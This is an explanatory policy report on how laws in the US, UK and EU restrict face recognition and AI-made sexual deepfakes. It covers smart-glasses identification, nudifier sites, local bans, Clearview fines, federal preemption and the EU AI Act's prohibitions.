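Glasses with a camera make this worse, because the wearer doesn't have to hold anything up. In the autumn of 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed that Meta's Ray-Ban glasses could be used to identify strangers. They streamed video from the glasses to Instagram, and a program on their computer picked out faces from the stream and submitted them to PimEyes. PimEyes returned web pages with similar faces, a language model worked out the most likely name from those pages, and a people-search site supplied a home address and phone number. The wearer read the result on a phone, and in a video the students greeted strangers as if they had met before.

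The students called the project I-XRAY, kept the code to themselves and published instructions for removing personal data from the databases it relied on. Those databases were the chokepoint, because the students used the glasses only as a camera and trained no face recognition model of their own. Without the face search site and the people-search site, they would have had no names for the strangers they filmed.

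Meta has since come close to offering something similar itself. The magazine WIRED found code in the glasses' phone app for NameTag, an unreleased feature that appeared designed to identify people in front of the wearer, according to *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026). Meta had added core components as early as January 2026 but had not switched the feature on, and said it was still only exploring the technology. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the software was already on 50 million phones.

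Meta removed the code within days of the report, as Miller (2026) also noted in *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app*. As of the latest reports, from June 2026, Meta's glasses have no working face recognition. Meta removed the code because of bad publicity, without an order from a regulator, and can put it back.

The episode shows that a single company can decide whether tens of millions of people get face recognition in their glasses. A law addressed to Meta, or to the app stores that distribute its app, would be easy to enforce, but it would not stop a wearer from doing what the students did. Horne mentions that hobbyists already disable the light that warns others when the glasses are recording, so some customers are willing to tinker. But they are few compared with the people who would try a built-in feature out of curiosity.

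### Sexual deepfakes

AI-made sexual images of real people are a harder case for use-based rules, because making one takes only an image model and a photo of the victim, which is often on social media, rather than a gallery of faces. Several capable image models are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Websites and apps usually known as nudifiers, which undress the person in an uploaded photo, let people make these images without running a model themselves.

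Lawmakers have intervened at four points: when someone makes an image, when someone shares it, when a platform hosts it, and when someone supplies the tool.

| Law | What it covers | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing such images | May 2025 |
| US Take It Down Act | Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | May 2026 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Creating them or asking someone to | February 2026 |
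| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Making or supplying the tools | June 2026 |
| EU amendment to the AI Act | Selling, supplying or using the tools | December 2026 |

The Take It Down Act applies equally whether the image came from a free model or a commercial one. Someone who knowingly publishes a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent faces up to two years in prison, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against platforms that ignore requests to remove such images within 48 hours. Publishing leaves evidence, since investigators have the image and the account that posted it. Britain has also adopted the 48-hour deadline, according to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026).

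However, removal comes after the harm, and somebody has to find the image first. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) raise both objections to the EU's older rules in *Targeted and Ignored*, and add that those rules put their strongest duties on the largest platforms while most of the material is on small sites, often offshore. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 of them, 46 women and four men, "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes. That broad category includes eight members, all women, who had manipulated images of themselves online at the time. It also includes another 22 who appeared on pages with a link to a nudifier next to their portrait or biography, which encourages visitors to make an image but doesn't prove that anyone did.

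The British offence of creating an image applies even to people who never share one. It took effect on 6 February 2026, as Olliers' *New Law Criminalises Deepfake Creation* explains. In practice, the police will mostly discover such an image when its maker shows it to someone or when officers search a device for another reason. The law gives victims recourse once an image is discovered, and it may deter people who didn't think of making one as a crime, but it can't do much about someone who makes images alone and tells no one.

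### Banning the tool without banning the model

Under Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, making, adapting or supplying a "thing" for use as a generator of intimate images is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which is broad enough to cover a model's parameters. Whether something counts as a generator depends on what a reasonable person would think it was for. Defendants are not guilty if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to stop people from using the generator without the consent of the person pictured.

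Under these tests, a programmer who retrains an open image model to undress people and posts the result faces serious legal risk, while the developer of the original model probably doesn't. Possessing such a tool is not an offence under this section. The same Act does punish possession of generators of child sexual abuse images, by up to five years in prison, so Parliament was willing to ban possession of some software but chose not to do so for tools that undress adults.

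The EU's version is more explicit about general-purpose models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits supplying an AI system in either of two situations. One is that the system is intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The other is that three things are true together:

- Such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of how the system works.
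- A user can get it without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

The law's preamble gives examples of safeguards, including training a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. It also says that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. So a developer may build a model that could make these images, as long as an ordinary user can't easily get them out of it. The law regulates a use but also sets a condition on the product, much as Virginia requires police software to do well in NIST's tests.

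Users break the EU law only if they set out to make the prohibited material. Even then, the AI Act doesn't count people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so national criminal law, rather than the Act, covers a teenager who uses AI at home to turn a classmate's photo into a fake nude.

This scheme is harder to apply to open-weight models, because a company can add a filter to a model on its own servers but can't change copies that other people have already downloaded. The preamble partly accounts for this by calling for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer released the system. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models too. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), by contrast, urged lawmakers to target only systems without adequate safeguards and not to endanger open-source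 development. The final text is closer to the second position, and stricter rules would have been hard to enforce against models already in circulation.

Regulators can reach the websites that host models more easily than the models' many users. Hugging Face, the largest of these websites, also lets people run models in the browser, on pages called Spaces. AI Forensics, a European research group, audited Spaces that could generate sexual images and found that only 3% moderated their output, The Next Web reports. Hugging Face's rules already forbid nonconsensual sexual images. The company could enforce them against Spaces running on its own computers without affecting anyone who uses a model lawfully at home.

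### Enforcement in 2026

Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, was the year's first big case. Its maker was well known and ran the model on its own servers, which gave regulators advantages they lack against anonymous websites. After users flooded X with sexualized edits of real people's photos, Malaysia and Indonesia banned the app and Britain opened a formal investigation. In January X said it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

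POLITICO's *It’s not over, Europe’s regulators tell X* reports that the announced change applied only to public posts addressed to Grok, not to the separate Grok assistant within X, and that the problem persisted for users in Brussels, Paris and London. In the United States, 37 state attorneys general took some action against xAI, Grok's developer, according to a WIRED count cited by Biometric Update. Of these, 35 did so by signing an open letter.

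The affair had more effect on legislation. The British Parliament had made creating deepfakes an offence in the summer of 2025, but the government hadn't brought the offence into force. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) credits the outcry over Grok with ending the delay. The offence of supplying the tools followed on 29 June, and the Home Office published its police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October.

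Knowing which company is responsible doesn't help much if nobody makes it act. X was also slow to deal with advertising for other companies' nudifiers. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* describes accounts with "Nudify" or "Clothes Off" in their names, which any text search would find. When the group reported one post, X replied that the post didn't violate its policies.

The EU's ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). That morning, nine of the ten most visited nudifier websites still worked in Germany and Italy (Mantzarlis, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, 2026). The ten had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total. The remaining site, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans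 AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026).

Mantzarlis also tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of a woman or man who doesn't exist. None refused the picture because of its content, eight began to undress it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites mostly rely on users ticking a box to confirm that they have consent, so they would probably also undress a photo of a real classmate. The test doesn't strictly prove that the sites break the law, because the law protects only identifiable people.

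One day is too short a time to judge the ban, which carries a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. But there were signs well before it began that enforcement would be difficult. Soares (2026) wrote in June that many national authorities still lacked the legal powers to enforce it. Ireland, where Meta and Google have their European headquarters, had set up its AI Office only five months before the ban began. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has been targeted by deepfakes, compared the situation to "a speed limit without speed cameras."

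### The companies behind the websites

Nudifier sites depend on identifiable companies, even when the sites' owners are hidden. In an earlier sample of ten sites, Indicator found that five used Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds them up, and six let visitors log in with a Google account. On the day the EU ban began, Mantzarlis found nudifier sites still using such services, and advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one site. At least two sites sent photos to a model that they labeled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

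Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) reports that Morgan, Farid and Nightingale checked 400 web addresses in February and March 2026 and identified 88 websites that host the finished images, 38 of which were devoted to them. Cloudflare appeared most often as the hosting provider, Google as the provider of certificates and advertising, and Proton Mail as the email service.

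Sites can replace all of these services. A site that loses its Google login can ask for an email address, and one that loses Cloudflare can find another host, perhaps a slower one in a country that doesn't cooperate. Losing card payments would probably hurt more, because these sites are businesses. Mantzarlis (2025) estimated in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* that the trade earned up to $36 million a year. Some customers would pay in cryptocurrency, but a curious teenager with a debit card might well give up.

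Shultz and colleagues propose duties for app stores, payment providers, hosts and the companies that register web addresses, and liability for those that fail to prevent abuse. Under the milder British Act, an internet company that unknowingly stores a nudifier for a customer commits no offence if it removes the tool promptly once it knows. Hosts therefore don't have to inspect everything their customers upload, but someone else must find and report the nudifiers. The European Commission has begun by asking Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading.

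Closing a website doesn't always remove it from search results. Shultz and colleagues found search results for 26 members of the European Parliament that led to websites that no longer existed, in some cases because authorities had seized them. They want search engines to automatically drop every result for a seized address, which seems to take little effort and be hard to object to.

### Which prohibitions survive free models

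A prohibition can still work when anyone can download the model if violators can be identified, need a scarce input, or have to act in public. Authorities can prevent violations by restricting the scarce input and can discover violations committed in public, but they can punish only the violators they can identify.

A ban on face recognition in shops and stadiums works well because the violator has a fixed address and usually reveals the system by acting on its results. A ban on apps that name strangers depends mostly on keeping large galleries of identified faces scarce, and it becomes much weaker if governments let them multiply or someone leaks one. Sharing a sexual deepfake is public but often anonymous, so rules against it remove images more reliably than they punish the people who made them.

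Neither capability gives regulators much control over someone who acts alone, at home, with a single photo. A law can still give the victim a remedy if the act comes to light. It can also put the convenient version of the tool out of reach, which can deter many people. Austin's ban seems to have prevented most searches, although getting around it took only an email. Installing and adjusting an image model takes more effort than that, and most of the people behind those 38 million monthly visits have presumably never tried.

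To also stop the determined minority, a government would have to act before a model is released, because nobody can recall it afterwards. It is about a decade too late to do that for face recognition.

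## What happens when a local ban meets a company that sells everywhere?

A city can enforce its rules against a shop because the shop can't leave and keep its customers, but a vendor usually has customers in many other places. Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera business, sells across the United States and Canada, while Portland, Oregon, has about 0.2% of the US population. If a city bans a feature that a company sells in all its markets, the company can drop the feature everywhere, switch it off in that city, or ignore the ban.

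### What the choice depends on

Suppose a doorbell company earns $100 million a year from face recognition. A city with 0.2% of its customers bans the feature, and running a separate version for that city would cost $100,000 a year. These invented figures show how the company's options compare.

| Response | Yearly cost to the company |
|---|---|
| Drop the feature everywhere | $100 million |
| Switch it off in the city | $200,000 in lost profit + $100,000 = $300,000 |
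| Ignore the ban | Chance of having to pay × amount |

If a lawsuit could cost the company $10 million, it should switch the feature off once it thinks the chance of paying is above 3%. If the company has no office, bank account or other property that a court can reach, the chance of paying may be close to zero, and then the size of the penalty hardly matters.

A bigger market changes this less than one might expect. If the ban covered California, with about 12% of the population, switching the feature off there would cost roughly $12 million, far less than $100 million. Carmakers sometimes build all their cars to California's standards because a second production line is expensive. A second setting in an app is cheap, so a strict local rule on software will usually stay local. The exceptions are when a company can't tell which people the rule protects, or when the rule is so easy to follow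 that the company may as well follow it everywhere.

### Doorbells and convenience stores in Portland

Portland's council unanimously passed its ban on private use on September 9, 2020, and it took effect on January 1, 2021, according to the City of Portland. The ban forbids private entities to use face recognition in "places of public accommodation," roughly businesses and other places open to the public. Besides the exception for people's own phones, City of Portland's *34.10.040 Exceptions* lets companies use face recognition where another law requires them to.

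Ring, Google and Wyze all sell home cameras with face recognition, and none has dropped the feature nationwide, but they restrict it in different places. Ring's version tells a camera's owner that "Chris" is at the door, instead of a person. Ring's *Familiar Faces* says the feature is unavailable in Illinois, Texas, Portland and Quebec "due to specific legislation." Google's *Troubleshoot familiar face detection* mentions only Illinois. Wyze blocks its version in Illinois and limits it in ten other places, including New York City and Oregon.

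Ring seems to be doing more than Portland's ban requires, since a private front door is not normally a place of public accommodation. But some customers will mount a doorbell outside a shop, and leaving out one city is cheaper than arguing about them in court. People injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 a day plus attorneys' fees, according to JD Supra's *Portland's New Facial Recognition Ban Increases Litigation Risk, Creates Uncertainty*. EFF thinks legal risk also explains why Ring avoids Illinois and Texas.

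In December 2022, two customers claimed in a lawsuit that Jacksons, a convenience store chain from Idaho, still used face recognition in three of its 33 Portland stores despite the ban. InfoLawGroup's *Portland's Facial-Recognition Ban Sees its First Lawsuit; Baltimore's Ban Expires* describes the case as apparently the first under the ordinance. Biometric Update's *Biometric data privacy cases expand beyond BIPA with new filing in Oregon* reports that, before the ban, signs at Jacksons stores asked customers to look at a camera so that the software could compare their faces with a list of unwelcome people.

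The plaintiffs in *Norby v. Jackson Food Stores* asked for more than $10 million on behalf of all affected customers. At $1,000 a day, one person could claim at most about $700,000 for the nearly two years between the start of the ban and the lawsuit, so the plaintiffs could reach the larger sum only if a court added up the claims of many customers. Depending on how a court reads "per day," a chain that ignores the ban could owe hundreds of thousands of dollars or more than $10 million.

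### From a sign in New York City to a ban in Buffalo

Since 2021, New York City has required stores that collect customers' biometric data to post a conspicuous notice at their entrances. Customers can sue a store that doesn't, as Nixon Peabody's *New York City biometric law* (2023) explains. In March 2023 a customer sued Amazon, alleging that its cashierless Go stores lacked proper signs. Such suits have not always succeeded. Baker Botts' *Amazon and Starbucks Escape Biometric Privacy Class Action in Federal Court* describes one over palm scans that ended after nearly two years, when both sides agreed to dismiss every claim.

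Still, the signs that appeared at Wegmans supermarkets in Manhattan and Brooklyn in January 2026 prompted reporters elsewhere to ask the company about its other stores. Wegmans confirmed that it used face recognition in several states but would not say where, according to WSHU's *Wegmans using facial recognition technology in 'a small fraction' of stores* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is Wegmans collecting shoppers' biometric data at its Philly-area stores?* (2026) reported that the company did not answer questions about its stores in the Philadelphia suburbs.

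Wegmans mentions posting signs only in New York City, where it says it is complying with local requirements, although signs cost almost nothing and it could have posted them at every store with the cameras. Its reluctance to name other stores suggests that it feared its customers' reaction more than the cost of the signs. The company also says that it uses face data only to spot people it has previously flagged for misconduct, and that it collects no retinal scans or voice prints, although the signs mentioned eyes and voices.

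The city's rule thus did not change what Wegmans disclosed in its other stores, but it gave people elsewhere a reason to ask. Audacy's *Unknown if Wegmans is collecting biometric data in Western New York* quotes Jeanne Vinal, a legislator in Erie County, which includes Buffalo, as saying that otherwise "I don't think we would have known about it."

Vinal's colleague Lawrence Dupre first proposed a rule much like New York City's. The Buffalo Criterion's *Legislator Lawrence J. Dupre Introduces "Biometrics Transparency and Privacy Act" Local Law* reported that his January draft required signs and prohibited the sale of biometric data. He later decided that a sign amounted to permission. Next City's *Retailers are collecting your biometrics. Some local governments are fighting back* (2026) quotes him saying that a ban was right "because the data itself is the danger." Seven Democrats voted for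 the ban and three Republicans against it. One of the three, Lindsay Lorigo, had proposed a rule that only required signs, but the legislature never voted on it, according to WBEN's *Erie County's biometrics ban may end up in court*.

The Erie County legislature passed the ban on April 30, 2026. Mark Poloncarz, the county executive, signed it on May 26, and it took effect on June 5, according to *Erie County's New Biometrics Transparency and Privacy Act* (Clark, 2026), which cites the county's announcement. Next City's article wrongly gives April 30 as the date of the signing.

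The law covers nonprofits that serve the public as well as businesses. As Poloncarz assured them, they may keep ordinary security footage as long as they don't share it with third parties. Copeland and Ryan (2026), in *Erie County Becomes First County in New York State to Ban Collection*, point out that employers can still use fingerprint time clocks because the law protects only customers. The law also exempts financial institutions.

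A business that already held such data had 30 days to report it to the county and post a public notice, then another 30 to swear that it had deleted all of it. According to Erie County's *County Executive Poloncarz Signs Biometrics Bill into Law*, a business that breaks the law gets 30 days to fix the problem, after which it may owe $1,000 a day for continuing to collect data, or up to $5,000 a day for failing to destroy old data.

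A large supermarket chain could afford a full year of the $1,000 fines. But the county can also refer a case to its own attorney or the state attorney general, who can ask a court for other remedies. Clark notes that the law also preserves customers' right to bring their own claims. Finding violations is the harder problem. Jeff Rinaldo, a local security expert, told WBEN that enforcement might be difficult, while Dupre said the county had an effective system.

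WBEN also reported that experts expected a legal challenge, but no lawsuit against the ban has come to light. Wegmans has not publicly confirmed that it ever used face recognition in Erie County, so outsiders can't tell whether the law made it switch anything off. If the company held face data there, the county should have a notice from it. The county could easily show whether the law had any immediate effect by publishing a list of these notices.

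Other governments responded differently to the same news. Onondaga County Legislature's *Local Law 2 Biometric Data* (2026), adopted on May 5 in the county around Syracuse, exempts financial institutions and information collected for employment. In Connecticut, two senior state senators proposed in January to ban face recognition in shops, and Connecticut Senate Democrats (2026) cited the signs at Wegmans as a reason. The law the governor signed in May instead requires signs and lets companies match faces only against a database they alone maintain, according to EPIC's *Connecticut Enacts Third Update to CT Data Privacy Act* (2026). That appears to rule out a watchlist shared by several chains, but one chain can still run its own.

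New York City may replace its signs with a ban. The bill pending there would let customers sue for up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless violation, Lane reports. Madison Square Garden, the bill's most prominent target, would find a ban hard to ignore because the arena has property that a court can seize and can't easily move out of the city.

### How Illinois changed business elsewhere

Illinois allows face recognition, but its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to inform people in writing and get their written consent before it collects a scan of their face. People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over an intentional or reckless one. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that they don't need to show any harm beyond the violation itself.

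For a company with a million users in Illinois, even the lower amount adds up to $1 billion. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case about the software that suggested names for people in photos. In November 2021, months after a judge approved the deal, its parent company, Meta, shut down the system worldwide and said it would delete the templates of more than a billion people. Meta gave several reasons, including uncertainty about future regulation, so Illinois law doesn't fully explain the shutdown. Google settled a similar case over Google Photos for $100 million and kept the feature.

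A state can make its law expensive to ignore even without giving individuals the right to sue. In Texas only the attorney general can enforce the biometric law, and Meta agreed in 2024 to pay the state $1.4 billion. Illinois has meanwhile reduced its penalties. In 2023 its supreme court decided that every scan counted as a separate violation, which could have bankrupted employers whose staff clocked in with a fingerprint twice a day. The legislature responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one award for repeated scans by the same company.

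Clearview AI could not handle Illinois the way Ring does. Ring knows where its doorbell cameras are, but a photo copied from the web rarely shows where the person in it lives. Clearview told a court in 2020 that it was trying to exclude photos with signs that they came from Illinois, such as location data in the file. Many photos online have no such data, so Clearview would have had to find out who the Illinois residents were before it could remove them all.

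The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview in an Illinois court in 2020, and the two sides settled in May 2022. Clearview agreed never to give most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its database. It also agreed not to sell access to anyone in Illinois, including the police, until May 2027. Police in other states can still subscribe, so police in Leander, Texas, could run searches for detectives in Austin.

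This is the clearest case of one state's law restricting face recognition sales across the country, but the restriction applies nationwide because Clearview agreed to it. No judge ruled that Illinois could stop Clearview from selling to a shop in Ohio. Clearview had already said in 2020 that it was cancelling its private customers' accounts, so it probably gave up little by agreeing. Other states can't count on getting the same terms from a company whose main customers are shops.

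Clearview had little money to settle a separate class action under the Illinois law. Biometric Update's *BIPA defendants take their fates out of courts; Samsung can't avoid arbitration* reported that the company had agreed to a settlement, with the terms still undisclosed. The final deal, which a federal judge approved in March 2025, offered no immediate cash. It gave the people whose faces Clearview had collected a claim, estimated at about $52 million, to 23% of the company's value, so they will get more money if Clearview does well.

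### Fines that nobody can collect

European regulators have imposed larger penalties on Clearview but achieved less. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France demanded another €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it was complying with the original decision, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. These penalties total €95.7 million.

There is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of the fines. The company has no office in the European Union and says that EU law doesn't apply to it. The regulators disagree, since the EU's data protection law also covers foreign companies that monitor the behavior of people in the EU. But American courts traditionally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments, though they will enforce an Illinois judgment in any other state. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal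 complaint against Clearview and its managers because the regulators had found no way to enforce their decisions. A criminal case could put the managers at risk if they travel to Europe.

Britain has spent years in litigation over whether it can fine Clearview. Its privacy regulator fined the company about £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in October 2023 because Clearview's customers were by then all foreign police and security agencies, or their contractors, and the tribunal thought those customers' activities fell outside British data protection law. In October 2025 a higher tribunal reversed that decision. It held that Clearview's work was related to monitoring people in Britain even if its customers did the monitoring, and that a private company was not exempt from the law just because it served foreign governments. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to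 consider the rest of Clearview's appeal.

The European rules have worked better against Clearview's potential customers than against the company itself. Sweden's privacy regulator fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) in 2021 because officers had used Clearview unlawfully. The Dutch regulator warned organizations in the Netherlands that they could also expect heavy fines for using Clearview. Regulators can find and fine a European police force or shop that subscribes to Clearview, so they can keep the company out of the local market even if it never pays a fine itself. This doesn't help Europeans whose faces Clearview shows to customers elsewhere.

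PimEyes, the face search site that the Harvard students used with their smart glasses, is even harder to pursue. Two Polish programmers started it in 2017. By 2020 it belonged to a company registered in the Seychelles. Giorgi Gobronidze, an academic in Georgia, took it over at the end of 2021 through a company in Dubai, and the site has also listed an address in Belize. A German state regulator opened proceedings against PimEyes in December 2022, but the site kept operating.

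These moves make it slower to establish whom a regulator should fine and which country's courts could help. They don't prove that the owners were fleeing regulators, since companies have other reasons to register in such places. Unlike Clearview, PimEyes sells to ordinary people over the internet, so it needs to receive their payments. Regulators might get further by approaching the companies that process those payments than by sending another letter to Belize.

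### Can Washington overrule the local bans?

Companies can also ask for preemption, in which the law of a higher level of government overrides state or local law. The main argument for it is that a company can't reasonably follow hundreds of different rules. Opponents reply that Congress rarely writes rules of its own, so preemption can leave people without any rules.

In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restrict AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Face recognition is an AI system by any usual definition, so Portland's ban would probably have become unenforceable. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

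President Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome and to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the laws remain in force unless a court or Congress overturns them.

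The order also asked White House advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI rules except on certain subjects, including child safety and the states' own purchase and use of AI. A ban on police use of face recognition would fit the exception for government use fairly well, but a ban on its use in supermarkets would not.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a much narrower proposal, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of an AI model. States could still regulate what happens after a model's release, including how companies distribute, offer and use it. The bans in Portland and Erie County would survive, as would the Illinois consent rule, at least where it applies to a shop or an app. The Future of Privacy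 Forum expects the draft to affect mainly the laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois.

Brad Carson of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft would turn today's floor for state laws "into a federal ceiling," according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. A commission of House Democrats also declined to support the draft.

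The distinction between development and use won't always be clear. Suppose one state requires developers to test face recognition software on women and men before releasing it, and another forbids shops to use software that hasn't passed such a test. The draft would probably block the first law and allow the second. Yet a vendor that wants to sell to shops in the second state would still have to run the test. Virginia already regulates police use this way, by requiring the software to reach a minimum score in NIST's tests. States that lost the power to regulate development could recover some of it by setting conditions on use.

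There is still a good reason to treat laws on use and laws on development differently. Ring can switch face recognition off in Portland and leave it on in Seattle, so Portland's rule doesn't affect customers elsewhere. A developer can't easily train a frontier model one way for California and another way for Texas. One state's rule about training may determine how the model is built for everyone, including people in other states who have no vote on the rule. The objection to a patchwork of state laws is much stronger for rules on development than for rules on use. But it supports a federal rule on development and doesn't justify blocking state rules without writing one.

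Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is narrower still in what it regulates. It would regulate the development and deployment of "frontier models," defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties would fall on developers that took in over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development within three years. The version dated July 22 still has blanks for the bill's number and committee.

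Face recognition is nowhere near this threshold. A large network like ArcFace needs about 70 billion operations to learn from one photo once. If it goes through 40 million photos 20 times, the total is

70 billion × 40 million × 20 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁹ operations,

or less than a millionth of the threshold. Such a network also isn't a general-purpose model. A preemption clause limited to the models that this bill regulates would not affect local face recognition laws, while one that covered all AI systems, like the moratorium of 2025, would.

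The federal moratorium on face recognition that returned to Congress in September 2026 would push the states in the opposite direction. The 2021 version would have restricted federal agencies and cut off federal support for state and local police forces that used the technology (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal and Lawmakers Introduce Bicameral Legislation*, 2021). A state could have kept its grants by adopting a similar ban.

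Congress can't order a state to pass a law, but it may attach conditions to the money it gives. The moratorium's sponsors proposed this method to encourage state AI laws, while Trump's order uses it to discourage them. Such a condition works only on governments that need the grant, so it wouldn't affect supermarkets, which don't receive police grants.

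## How does the European Union prohibit uses of face recognition?

Congress has never adopted a national list of prohibited AI uses. The European Union has one in Article 5 of its AI Act, and four of the prohibitions concern faces or other biometric data. (The ban on tools for sexual deepfakes is a later addition to the same list.)

The four prohibitions took effect on February 2, 2025, and the rules on fines followed on August 2. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is the same maximum as for deepfake tools. But each country decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities, so in some countries a police force that breaks the law may face no fine.

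### What each ban covers

| Practice | Selling or supplying the system | Using it |
|---|---|---|
| Building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Prohibited, with exceptions | Prohibited, with exceptions |
| Sorting individuals by sensitive traits | Prohibited, with exceptions | Prohibited, with exceptions |
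| Identifying people in real time in public places for law enforcement | Not covered | Prohibited, with exceptions |

The Act's terms for the middle column are "placing on the market," which means offering a system in the EU for the first time, and "putting into service," which means supplying it to a deployer for first use or starting to use one's own. The bans on scraping and emotion recognition therefore apply to vendors as well as deployers, as the law firm Freshfields points out. The official text of *Article 5* bans only "the use" of real-time identification. A vendor may sell a live face recognition system to the police, and only the police break the law if they use it without permission. This follows from the ban's exceptions, such as searching for a kidnapped child, which police could hardly use if nobody were allowed to sell them the software.

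The bans also have different legal bases. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the police ban relies on the EU's powers over data protection, while most of the bans rely on its powers over the internal market. As a result, the police ban doesn't bind Denmark, which has opted out of EU rules on policing, and binds Ireland only in part.

The scraping ban applies to systems that "create or expand" face recognition databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security footage. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the ban doesn't cover a collection of faces for training or testing a model if nobody uses it to identify the people in it. Stevens & Bolton, another law firm, adds that scraping photos of specific people or a predefined group is not prohibited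 either. So the ban restricts the large galleries that face recognition depends on, not the models. But because the wording describes systems that build a gallery, a police force that only searches one built by somebody else could argue that the ban doesn't apply.

The ban on emotion recognition protects employees and students, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. It prohibits a supermarket from using cameras to measure its cashiers' moods, but not its customers' moods.

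The ban on sorting people covers systems that use biometric data to infer someone's race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. Age is not on the list, so the ban does not stop an advertising screen from estimating a passerby's age. The ban exempts the labeling of lawfully acquired images, so a developer can check whether its training photos include enough people of each skin color.

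### Shops and stadiums

Article 5 of the AI Act bans real-time identification only for law enforcement, so it doesn't prohibit a shop from comparing its customers' faces with a watchlist. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* leaves other purposes to Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

Article 9 prohibits anyone from processing biometric data to identify a person unless an exception applies. The main exceptions for a business are explicit consent and a law that serves a substantial public interest. Getting consent is impractical for a shop that checks faces at the door against a watchlist, as it is under Syracuse's rule, so the shop usually has to rely on a national law. This is close to a ban, but a regulator has to examine each system to establish that it is illegal.

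Italy's data protection authority has repeatedly acted against uses of face recognition. It fined eCampus, a private online university, €50,000 for checking attendance with face recognition (OECD, *Italian University Fined for Unlawful Use of Facial Recognition in Online Courses*, 2026). It also suspended a system at Milan's Linate airport that let passengers board by showing their faces. Passengers had signed up voluntarily, but the authority objected to how the system stored their face templates. Bottari and Currao use the Linate case to examine how the GDPR and the AI Act overlap (*Riconoscimento facciale*, 2026).

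### When police may identify people in real time

Article 5 lets police use real-time identification in public places for three purposes:

- Searching for missing people or for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation.
- Preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
- Finding or identifying a suspect in a serious crime. The crime must be on a list in the Act, which includes murder and terrorism, and must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

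Even then, police may look only for particular people. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and get approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must ask for it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete what they collected.

Police may use real-time identification under these exceptions only if their country has passed a law that says who can give approval and for which of the three purposes. A country may allow all three purposes, some of them, or none.

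The Act is much more lenient about searches of recorded footage. It classifies them as high-risk, so police may run them under certain conditions. The EU has also postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, according to noze's *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026).

### How the total ban became a partial one

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 with a shorter list of prohibited practices. According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the proposal covered subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, some social scoring and some real-time identification by police. The ban on identification by police already had exceptions.

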